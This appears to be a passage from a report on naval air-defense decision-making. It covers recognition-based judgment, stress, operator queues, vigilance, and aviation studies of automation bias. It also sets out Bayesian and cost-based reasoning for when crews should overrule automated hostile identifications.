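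Of the 183 decisions, 103 were about what was going on. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the officers made about 87 percent of these by matching features to a familiar pattern, and the other 13 percent by building a story. The remaining 80 decisions were about what to do. The officers chose the action by recognition in 95 percent of these, and compared several options in only 5 percent, or about four decisions.

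Of the 80 actions, 20 were final courses of action, 24 put the ship in a better position, 22 managed resources and 14 gathered more information. The officers spent most of their effort understanding the situation and improving their ability to respond to it. The TADMUS researchers therefore focused more on helping officers assess contacts than on helping them choose between responses.

Story building deserves more attention than its 13 percent might suggest, because people turn to it when facts conflict or are missing. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors arrange evidence into a story of causes and intentions, which then determines their verdict. On the Vincennes, a coordinated attack would have explained the gunfight, the silent aircraft and the distant patrol plane in a single story, while the true explanation needed three separate causes.

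Analysts produced these percentages by sorting officers' memories into categories. The Vincennes testimony showed that such memories are an imperfect guide to what people noticed. The study also did not measure how often officers were right when they relied on recognition.

### When a situation only looks familiar

Critics of deciding by recognition can reply that an expert is most dangerous when a new situation looks like an old one. He acts quickly and confidently on the old pattern, and his experience makes him less likely to look for the difference. Psychologists in an older tradition distrusted hurried decisions in general. They called a rapid, selective search "hypervigilant" and considered it defective. They recommended a systematic "vigilant" search, in which a person reviews every alternative before choosing.

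*Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (Johnston, Driskell and Salas, 1997) compared the two styles on a simulated naval task under normal and stressful conditions. People who searched selectively and decided quickly (the hypervigilant style) did better than those who worked through the data systematically (the vigilant style). This is good evidence that a full review can be the wrong procedure when contacts keep arriving. It is weaker evidence about contacts that look like something they are not, because a simulated task needs answers that the experimenters can score, and its cues usually point toward those answers.

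A fire commander sees hundreds of fires over a career and finds out within minutes if he has misread a building, whereas most naval officers have never fired at a real attacker. Much of their experience in air defense comes from exercises, where an aircraft flying at the ship often represents the enemy. An officer can therefore become very good at recognizing an attack without learning what an airliner running late looks like on the same screen.

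The model does include a safeguard, because a person who recognizes a pattern also expects certain things to follow and can reconsider if they don't. Captain Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the radar signals he would expect from an attacker were missing, but the false report of a descent then matched what he would expect in an attack.

A slower, more formal analysis would have started from the same false report, so the case is a weaker argument against pattern recognition than it first appears. It does show how much the method depends on accurate cues. An officer with three or four minutes probably has no alternative to recognizing a pattern, but he can still ask which single observation would differ if the pattern were wrong, and read that value from the console himself.

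Klein's list of ways information technology may hinder expertise includes excessive data, displays that obscure the big picture, and "pre-processed data". If automation shows an officer only a "suspect" label, he doesn't see the turns and speed changes that might have helped him recognize the aircraft.

### Stress narrows attention to one's own job

Under stress, people attend to fewer things. This often helps, because people under attack should ignore tomorrow's maintenance schedule. But they may also miss a cue that matters, as when an officer follows one inbound aircraft so closely that he forgets the others. Stress also reduces working memory, so people can keep less of what they notice in mind.

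Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, extended this idea from individuals to groups. They proposed that stressed team members think less about the team and more about their own tasks. In their experiment, stress narrowed this team perspective, and teams with a narrower perspective performed worse. When they statistically controlled for team perspective, stress had a much weaker effect on performance.

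That pattern is consistent with stress making people think less about the team, which then makes the team perform worse. It does not prove that sequence, because a statistical adjustment cannot rule out another cause that affects both team focus and performance. The idea is still useful in a combat information center, where nearly every check on an error depends on someone paying attention to more than his own console. A radar operator who knows that an aircraft is climbing may hear a shipmate report that it is diving and say nothing, because altitude reports are not his job.

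Researchers have disagreed about how stress affects authority in a group. Driskell and Salas contrast the common claim that decisions become concentrated at the top with earlier findings that both senior and junior members become more receptive to information from others. A crew could show both effects at once if the captain makes the decision himself but, having no time to check, relies heavily on his subordinates' reports. An operator who confidently reports something false may then have more influence than he would under less stress.

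### How a queue forms before the operator is fully busy

Overload depends on the amount of work as well as the operator's state. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how to analyze an operator's work as a flow of separate tasks, so that designers can follow the workload through the system. Designers can use the same approach to estimate how long a new contact will wait before anyone looks at it.

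Suppose one operator assesses every new contact, and an assessment takes 8 seconds on average. If contacts arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 8 seconds, he could handle 7.5 a minute and none would have to wait. Real contacts arrive irregularly, so three may appear together while he is still working on another, and he cannot use the idle seconds he had a minute earlier to assess them.

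In the simplest queue with random arrivals, the share of time an operator is busy equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average assessment time. If six contacts arrive each minute and take an average of 8 seconds each to assess, the operator has 48 seconds of work per minute and is busy 80 percent of the time. The average wait equals the busy share times the average assessment time, divided by the idle share. Here, that is 0.8 × 8 ÷ 0.2, or 32 seconds.

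| New contacts per minute | Time the operator is busy | Average wait before assessment starts | Average time until assessment ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 9 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 67% | 16 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 80% | 32 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 7 | 93% | 112 seconds | 120 seconds |

Going from six to seven contacts a minute adds only 8 seconds of work each minute but 80 seconds of waiting. At eight a minute, the work exceeds the operator's capacity, and the queue grows as long as contacts keep arriving at that rate. A commander who sees an operator coping well with five or six contacts a minute could easily underestimate how close the operator is to falling behind.

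The table assumes that contacts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one operator handles them in order, one at a time, without dropping any. It also assumes that assessment times vary widely around an average of 8 seconds, following an exponential distribution. If every assessment took exactly 8 seconds, the average waits would be half as long, 16 seconds at six contacts a minute and 56 seconds at seven. The figures are long-run averages, so a short burst that begins with an empty queue would usually cause less delay. Delays would be longer than the table shows in a coordinated attack, where contacts arrive together, or when contacts need a second look.

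Operators can shorten the queue by spending less time on each contact. If the operator in the example skips a two-second check and so takes 6 seconds per contact, the average wait at seven contacts a minute falls from 112 seconds to 14. A reduction that large helps explain why busy operators stop cross-checking the software's labels.

### Eighty-three seconds

Whether a 32-second wait matters depends on the contact. A missile that flies at 300 meters per second and first appears on radar at 25 kilometers will reach the ship in about 83 seconds, so the crew has less time than that to decide.

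Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometers away, with an interceptor that averages 900 meters per second. The incoming missile reaches that distance 67 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs nearly 6 seconds to get there. On the Vincennes, 17 seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and the launch. With the same delay, the crew would have to identify the contact and decide to fire within about 44 seconds of detection.

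At six contacts a minute, about a third of contacts would still be unassessed after 44 seconds. The average contact in the queue takes 40 seconds to clear, which seems just fast enough, but individual times vary a lot. At seven contacts a minute, 69 percent would still be unassessed after 44 seconds.

A sensible operator would look first at fast, inbound contacts rather than take every contact strictly in order, and ranking software can help him find these. Checking them first can save the ship if the ranking is right, but it leaves less time for the contacts lower on the list.

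### How many things can one person supervise?

Experiments suggest that operators' performance drops well before they are busy all the time. In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised highly autonomous missiles in flight, a job like redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles to new targets. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles on two screens while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and lost situation awareness.

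The experimenters noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They also proposed a more general limit, with performance falling significantly once a person is busy about 70 percent of the time. In the queue of 8-second assessments, where the theoretical maximum was 7.5 contacts a minute, an operator would reach that limit at just over five a minute, and the average wait would be about 19 seconds.

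These numbers do not apply directly to a crew identifying aircraft, because the participants were redirecting their own side's missiles and did not have to decide whether a silent contact was an airliner. The experiment tested only three group sizes, so the limit could be anywhere between 12 and 16 missiles. The 70 percent figure is more useful for planning because it can be compared across jobs, but planners would need to test it on the particular task.

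Operators also lose time noticing that an aircraft needs attention and recalling what it was doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) examined this delay in simulations of one person controlling several unmanned aircraft. Adding waiting times to the model reduced the predicted number of aircraft a person could control by up to 67 percent. A reduction of that size would lower a forecast of 12 aircraft per operator to about four. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting.

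The researchers expected less trouble with management by exception, in which automation does the work and a person steps in only when something goes wrong. Even there, the time needed to regain situation awareness reduced predicted capacity by 36 percent. The automatic engagement modes of Aegis and Patriot remove many tasks from the operator's queue, but for the same reason they may make each remaining task slower to start.

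Data links may increase the load further by bringing in contacts from other units. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, identify ten difficulties for people who supervise automation in heavily networked forces. A network can give a crew earlier warning, and so more time for each contact, but it can also raise the number of contacts the crew has to consider. The crew gains if warning time grows faster than the number of contacts.

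### Long, quiet watches

Crews spend most of their time with too little happening. A sailor may watch a screen for hours before a dangerous contact appears, and people get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) concluded in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* that watching for rare signals takes continuous effort, and that performance declines because people cannot sustain it. They measured how much workload and stress people felt during two types of monitoring task to test a 1997 proposal by Robertson and colleagues that people become "mindless" during a monotonous task and withdraw their effort from it.

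If the task exhausts sailors' attention, as Grier and colleagues concluded, crews need shorter turns at the screen and real breaks. Closer supervision might keep sailors alert if they had simply stopped trying. The conclusion also means that a crew may already be tired from a quiet watch when the first contact arrives.

Putting more people on the watch does not remove the problem. In *Team performance on monitoring tasks* (Ilgen, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 1995), 80 people worked in four-person teams on a naval command simulation for two three-hour sessions. Performance declined over time, as it does for individuals. It also dropped after a critical signal, which suggests that a team may be less ready for a second dangerous contact just after dealing with the first. An attacker could exploit this by sending two waves, and it could also endanger an airliner that happens to appear behind a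 real threat.

Automation relieves operators when there are many contacts, but it can make quiet periods worse by taking over the small tasks that kept them involved. This leaves them with more monitoring, which people do poorly for long stretches. Designers who consider only peak workload may therefore automate too much of the work in quiet periods.

Lack of sleep adds to the decline. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) assigned healthy adults to different sleep schedules in a laboratory. After two weeks with no more than six hours in bed each night, participants performed as badly on some tests of attention and working memory as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of how much worse they had become. A watchstander needs both abilities, though the study did not test aircraft identification. Fatigue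 was also a concern aboard USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024. If tired sailors misjudge their own condition in the same way, a commander cannot rely on them to report that they are unfit for a watch.

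## What have aviation experiments shown about reliance on automated aids?

People miss rare signals on a long watch even without automation. Aviation psychologists wanted to know whether automation makes people miss more of them. Airliners of the 1980s and 1990s had computers that navigated, calculated efficient routes and diagnosed faults, and this software was nearly always right. The experimenters deliberately made it err and recorded what people did.

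### Watching a machine while doing something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for faults. They had to step in when the routine missed one.

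For some people, the routine caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent, while for others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine had become much worse at noticing its failures, catching about a third of them, while those with the changing routine caught about four-fifths. The constant group included people whose routine missed nearly half the faults, so the routine's consistency, as well as its accuracy, seems to have made people less watchful.

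In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges. They caught the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. On a warship, a sailor whose only job is to check labels might catch an error that an adviser handling two radio circuits would miss.

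### A fire that was not there

A 1992 simulator study suggested that pilots might follow automated advice even when it is seriously wrong. During a fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 percent of them did so, compared with 25 percent of pilots using a traditional checklist.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by loading the wrong radio frequency. The pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures, even though the instruments showed the correct information.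 The more experienced pilots made more omission errors.

The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire while that engine's other readings stayed normal. Every pilot in the analysis shut the engine down. Yet when the researchers questioned them afterwards, the pilots said that such a message alone would not establish a fire.

About two-thirds of the pilots also remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had displayed none. The researchers called this "phantom memory." Vincennes crew members similarly testified to a descent that the tapes did not record. An operator who sincerely says he checked a second source may not have done so, so investigators need recordings of what he looked at.

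A pilot who thought the fire message was probably true could reasonably have shut down the engine. Airlines train pilots to act quickly on fire warnings, an airliner with two engines can fly on one, and a real fire can destroy the aircraft. The false memories are harder to explain this way, because a pilot who had knowingly acted without being certain would have no need to remember a second sign of fire.

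### The same task with and without an aid

The pilots' results could not show how many of the same failures they would have missed without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed this by testing 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator for their 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, gives the details.

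The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over about 67 minutes, 100 events needed attention. The aid gave correct advice on 88, failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

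Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid failed to flag (3 percent), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41 percent). When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65 percent). Nine of the 39 students in that analysis followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
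|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, but worse on the 12 events where it failed. They gave about 11 more correct responses when the aid was right and about six fewer when it failed. Aviation Today's article said that the gap on those 12 events should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

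Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. The experiment gave every event equal weight, whether the error was a missed gauge reading or a wrong button press. For a warship's crew, correctly identifying 11 more fishing boats or patrol planes would not make up for shooting down an airliner.

### Why do people stop checking?

One explanation is that checking takes effort, and people avoid effort when a shortcut usually works. If so, the bias should disappear when the contrary evidence is already in front of them. Skitka tested this by giving seventy students written scenarios in which they imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between 50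 and 90 percent.

Skitka scored a choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two other groups of students averaged −0.01 in a car scenario (69 students) and 0.04 in a nuclear plant scenario (61 students). Skitka concluded that people usually follow wrong advice because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and then discount it.

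However, the average does not show that the students in the airliner scenario formed two clusters, one leaning toward the computer and the other toward the gauges. Some people may therefore favor a machine even when they can see contrary evidence, which is the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Unlike a combat crew, the students also had unlimited time and an exact reliability figure for each source.

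People may also treat the machine as an authority. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group first found that believing computers make better decisions strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice when all the evidence was easy to see. In the group's later work, where the evidence took more effort to find, the relationship was weak. Both explanations can be right if effort determines whether people look at the evidence and trust determines what they do with it.

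The students in the 1999 experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated its accuracy. They thought its advice was correct about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Asking operators how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to find out how much they depend on it.

Research on groups has found that people often work less hard when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone. An operator might similarly treat an automated aid as another member of the group and leave part of the watching to it. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was about 0.6. But they answered the questionnaire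 after the task, so some may have reported this feeling to explain their own behavior to themselves. In a follow-up with 144 students, a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error.

Attention may matter more than any of these attitudes. An operator with several tasks watches the ones that seem most likely to need him, and these rarely include the automated ones. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had software to warn them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the software failed to flag a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

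In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential review in *Human Factors*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, in which attention plays the central role. Complacency arises mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as in the 1993 experiments. Experts show both problems, and practice alone does not remove them.

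Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in medical work with only one task, such as reading a scan for signs of cancer. The 1999 results also don't fully fit this explanation. If students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better with the aid, but they steered no better and reported just as much effort.

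The evidence best supports the view that competing tasks and the effort involved keep people from checking an automated aid's output. Trust in the aid seems to affect a smaller number of cases, in which people do check. Diffusion of responsibility has the weakest support as an explanation. If the same holds in combat, a crew is more likely to fail to read an airliner's civil IFF code than to read it and dismiss it.

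### When is an aid worse than no aid?

An unreliable aid can harm performance because people often keep using it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that aids less than about 70 percent reliable tended to make performance worse than having no aid.

The 1999 experiment allows a rough comparison. Correct advice raised the aided students' correct responses by an average of 0.13 per event, while missing or wrong advice lowered them by about 0.52. One failure therefore canceled the benefit of about four pieces of correct advice. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on one event in five, a reliability of about 80 percent. This calculation assumes that students would have relied just as heavily on a worse aid. They would probably have relied on it less, which would lower the threshold, so the two estimates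 are reasonably close.

Neither figure is a safe minimum for a weapon system. The 70 percent estimate is an average across laboratory tasks in which errors had different consequences, and it does not distinguish an aid that misses attackers from one that labels airliners as attackers. Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability affected performance more when workload was high, so a mediocre aid may do the most damage when a crew most wants help. This was apparently because busy people relied on the aid so they could keep up with their other tasks.

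Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor a machine. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people became worse at catching a system's failures as it became more reliable. An operator who has seen thousands of correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

A more reliable system can still be safer overall even if its operators monitor it less well. Suppose an older system mislabels 10 of every 100 tracks and its operators catch eight of the errors, so two get through. A newer system mislabels one in 100 and its operators catch only 30 percent of the errors, so an average of 0.7 per 100 tracks get through, about a third as many. The danger is in expecting operators to catch 80 percent of the new system's errors because they did so with the old one.

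### Is it a mistake to check rarely?

Some researchers doubt that these experiments demonstrate complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that an operator with several things to watch should look at each one about as often as its importance and failure rate justify. Even an operator who follows the best possible schedule will miss a failure that occurs while he is looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not prove that he was careless. To show complacency, an experimenter must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that he looked less often.

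The objection is reasonable for the 1993 experiments, which measured how many failures people caught rather than how often they looked. It applies less well to the commission errors in the 1999 study. Students did not have to guess when to look, because the wrong instruction appeared on the screen at a known moment, and they could compare it with a gauge on the same screen before pressing anything.

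To address the objection, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) identified the readings needed to confirm an aid's diagnosis of a fault in a simulated life-support system, then recorded which ones participants opened. Participants generally opened fewer than they needed. This is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure, but it does not settle the dispute, because a complete check is not always worth the time it takes.

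The value of a check depends on how often the system errs, how much harm an error would do and what else the operator could do with the time. Suppose software mislabels one track in 200 and a check takes 10 seconds. An operator who checks every label will spend about 33 minutes for each error he finds. That would be a poor use of his time if an error would only put a wrong entry in a log, but an excellent one if it would kill an airliner's passengers, unless the checking made him miss a real attack.

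The operator can avoid most of that work by checking only the labels someone is about to act on. If the crew considers firing at two of the 200 tracks, checking both takes 20 seconds. Moray and Inagaki's argument can therefore justify rare checks across the whole screen, but it gives little support for firing on an unchecked label when the crew has time to check it.

### From students and pilots to combat crews

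The participants in the 1999 study were undergraduates who earned course credit and had two five-minute practice runs. They had no career, passengers or ship at stake. Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in other studies, which partly addresses these limitations, but those studies were small. With 25 pilots, an observed rate of two-thirds is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to 85 percent.

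Small samples remain common because realistic simulators and airline pilots' time are expensive. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a later study by Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, that used 16 pilots. It concerned the risk that pilots who rely heavily on automation lose, over time, the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. If combat crews lose skills in the same way, an operator who questions an automated label may be less able to work out the correct one.

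Skitka writes that studies had repeatedly reproduced the basic pattern, but her own group did much of that work, often with the same simulator. Recent reviews broaden the evidence but do not repeat the cockpit experiments. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* because earlier reviews had concentrated on traditional computer aids. They focused on fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. Experiments on AI aids for choosing military targets are a separate body of evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues (2026) still consider automation bias a robust risk across many fields, but warn against claiming that people always rely too much on machines.

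Combat crews work under the conditions that produced these errors, since they handle several tasks at once and use software that is usually right. In the 1993 experiments, the decline appeared after about 20 minutes, and a naval watch lasts for hours. Accountability instructions did not significantly change the airline pilots' errors, so the seriousness of combat is less likely to prevent such errors.

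The error rates from these experiments do not apply directly to combat systems. In the 1999 experiment, the aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, so students had frequent chances to notice that it was fallible. A mature combat system may run for weeks without an important error, so its crew might check it less. But crew members know one another and train together for months, and a strange label may prompt one of them to speak up.

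The students also had gauges that were always right, which no combat crew has, so the experimenters could count any departure from the gauges as an error. A ship's crew has to compare uncertain sources, such as a label based on speed and course and an IFF reply that might come from a different aircraft. Sometimes the software is right and the contrary evidence is wrong, so an operator who learned from these experiments to distrust every automated label would make new mistakes.

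Skitka's nuclear-plant scenario is closer to a combat crew's choice, because one source indicated that a shutdown was needed and the other indicated that no action was. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown. Scores averaged 0.36 when that source was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges, with positive scores reflecting reliance on the computer. The tendency was stronger when failing to act could release radiation. A crew that fears a missile attack also sees great danger in waiting, so it may act on a false "hostile" label partly because the label implies a need to act, and it might do the same if the warning came from a shipmate.

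## When should an operator overrule an automated identification?

An operator who is thinking of overruling an automated identification has to consider how likely it is to be correct and how much harm would come from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it. Whether a crew that fears an attack is right to act on a "hostile" label depends on the same two factors.

### A good system can produce mostly false alarms

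The hit rate of an identification system is the share of hostile contacts that it flags as hostile. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that it flags as hostile. The chance that a flagged contact is hostile depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are hostile.

In a hypothetical example, a ship patrols an area where one contact in 50 is hostile, and its identification system flags 95 percent of hostile contacts and 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 contacts, 20 are hostile and 980 are harmless. The system flags 19 of the hostile contacts and 49 of the harmless ones, so about 28 percent of the 68 flagged contacts are hostile.

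If the ship then enters a battle in which half of all contacts are hostile, the system flags 475 hostile and 25 harmless contacts out of 1,000. A flagged contact is now hostile with probability 0.95, although the system has not changed. A crew that learned to trust the flags in battle would trust them far too much on patrol.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability with new evidence. If p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

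P(hostile, given a flag) = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Odds are easier than probabilities to use in a hurry. If one contact in 50 is hostile, the odds are 1 to 49. The system flags 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 19 (95 ÷ 5), which raises them to 19 to 49. If the system doesn't flag the contact, the odds are divided by 19 and fall to 1 to 931, or one hostile contact in every 932 unflagged ones.

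A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The hypothetical system classifies 95 percent of contacts correctly. Software that labeled every contact harmless would be right about 98 percent of contacts on patrol, but it would never warn of an attack.

### How strong does contrary evidence have to be?

An operator may know something that the software did not use. Suppose a flagged aircraft is also sending a civil IFF code, and harmless aircraft in the area do this five times as often as hostile ones. The code divides the odds that the aircraft is hostile by five, so the probability falls from 0.28 to 0.07 on patrol but only from 0.95 to 0.79 in the battle. The code is therefore a good reason to overrule the flag on patrol and a much weaker one in the battle.

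This works only if the code is separate evidence. If the software already used the code when it flagged the track, the operator would be counting it twice.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) analyzes the problem with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions based on noisy evidence. It treats the operator and the aid as two detectors. The operator should need less evidence of their own to call a contact hostile after an alert, and more without one. The gap between these two standards should depend only on how good the aid is.

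In experiments, people usually adjust their reliance on an aid in the right direction but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early study in which participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated that it was probably present. They generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better evidence. If operators also underuse mediocre aids and overuse good ones, telling them to trust automation more, or less, will reduce one problem and worsen the other.

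### Where to set the firing threshold

Even a correct probability does not settle whether to fire. Let q be the probability that a contact is hostile after the crew has weighed all the evidence. C1 is the cost of shooting a harmless contact, and C2 is the cost of sparing a hostile one. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C1, and holding fire has an expected cost of q × C2. Firing is the better choice when:

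(1 − q) × C1 < q × C2, or equivalently q > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If shooting a harmless contact and sparing a hostile one are equally bad, the crew should fire only when q, the probability that the contact is hostile, is above 0.5. If shooting a harmless contact is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. If sparing a hostile one is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. A crew on patrol would then fire at every flagged contact, because a flag alone gives a probability of 0.28. Out of 1,000 contacts, the crew would fire at 19 hostile ones and 49 harmless ones.

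A result like that is a reason to look again at the costs. C2 is usually less than the loss of the ship, since a hostile aircraft may not attack, its missile may miss, or the crew may get another chance to shoot. Besides the immediate deaths, C1 includes lower morale, excessive caution, strained alliances and lost civilian support, all listed in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011).

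The formula also assumes that the crew must decide immediately. If the crew still has time to send a fighter or repeat a query, doing so may produce evidence that moves the probability well away from the threshold. The comparison therefore applies fully only at the last moment when the ship can still defend itself.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, wrote in its report on combat identification that field commanders must set rules of engagement according to the situation. A commander who loosens those rules in effect lowers the whole crew's threshold for engaging. An operator who rejects a hostile identification because he knows the aircraft is an airliner is correcting the machine, but he is overruling his commander if he rejects it because he disagrees about how to weigh the risk of a mistaken shot against that of a missed attacker.

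### Fear of one mistake causes more of the other

The crews of the Stark and the Vincennes made opposite errors, and a navy that has just suffered one of these errors will want to prevent another by moving its cutoff for flagging a contact as a threat. Suppose the invented system gives each contact a threat score, and the scores of harmless and hostile contacts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The system flags every contact that scores above the cutoff. The table shows the results per 1,000 contacts on patrol when the designers move the cutoff.

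| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hostile contacts missed | Harmless contacts flagged | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 17% | 0.2 | 164 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 1 | 49 | 0.28 |
| High | 83% | 1% | 3.4 | 10 | 0.63 |

Designers who fear another Stark would choose the low cutoff. Compared with the middle cutoff, it prevents less than one missed attacker and adds 115 false flags per 1,000 contacts. They would need better evidence to reduce both errors at once, because better evidence moves the two curves further apart.

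Bryant and Smith faced this trade-off when they designed a shooting simulation. In pilot studies, participants worried so much about hitting friends that they were overly cautious. For the main experiments, the researchers told participants that enemy fighters who got past them were planning to attack an orphanage. This raised the apparent cost of sparing an enemy (C2 in the formula).

### "Friend" is a more reliable answer than "unknown"

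Some aids give two answers, one much more reliable than the other. In one design for infantry, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. A "friend" reply is nearly always right. If no answer comes back, the device displays "unknown," which is as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply from an aircraft.

In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated combat identification aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how much the aid changed a participant's general readiness to shoot. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their readiness more appropriately than those who did not.

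The right adjustment also depends on the mix of friends and enemies in the area. Suppose 90 percent of friendly transponders work and no civilians are present. Among 60 friends and 40 enemies, the device displays "unknown" for six friends and all 40 enemies, so 87 percent of the unknowns are enemies. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, it displays "unknown" for nine friends and all 10 enemies, so only 53 percent of the unknowns are enemies. A reliability figure that a soldier learned in training may therefore be badly wrong in the field unless a display updates it, even if the equipment works just as well.

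Bryant and Smith compared a rifle-mounted device with a handheld map of friendly positions. Their 24 volunteers, from a Canadian defense laboratory and local universities, engaged more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than with none. In a second experiment, the map lagged by ten seconds. Participants engaged about as many enemies as before but significantly more friends, whether or not the researchers had told them about the delay.

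Disclosure therefore helped in one study and not in the other. A person can use a reliability figure to decide how much to discount a reply, but someone who knows that a map is ten seconds old still does not know where friendly forces are now.

### What does a human check add?

On patrol, the hypothetical system flags 19 hostile and 49 harmless contacts out of 1,000 contacts. In this example, an operator must approve each flag before anyone fires, and he approves all 19 correct ones.

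| Check | Harmless contacts approved | Chance that an approved target is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0.28 |
| Operator rejects 10% of false flags | 44 | 0.30 |
| Operator rejects 80% of false flags | 10 | 0.66 |
| Operator rejects 80%, except for 30 that come from faulty data he also sees | 34 | 0.36 |

The operator who rejects 80 percent spares 39 harmless contacts and the one who mostly defers spares five, although an organization chart would show the same human approval in both cases.

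The last row assumes that 30 of the 49 false flags come from one bad input, such as an IFF reply from the wrong aircraft, and that the operator relies on the same reply. He cannot catch those 30, however careful he is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) notes more generally that if a person's information and a machine's were perfectly correlated, one of them would be redundant. A second officer at the same screen can catch a misreading, but to catch a bad measurement the crew needs another source, such as a fighter pilot who can see the aircraft or a controller who cleared it for take-off.

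People can also lose their independence by copying one another. If everyone on a team repeats the first answer, the team has made only one judgment. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Disagreements help team perception, study finds* (2020) describes research on teams that identified armored vehicles relying only on their training and each other, and suggests that disagreement may help them.

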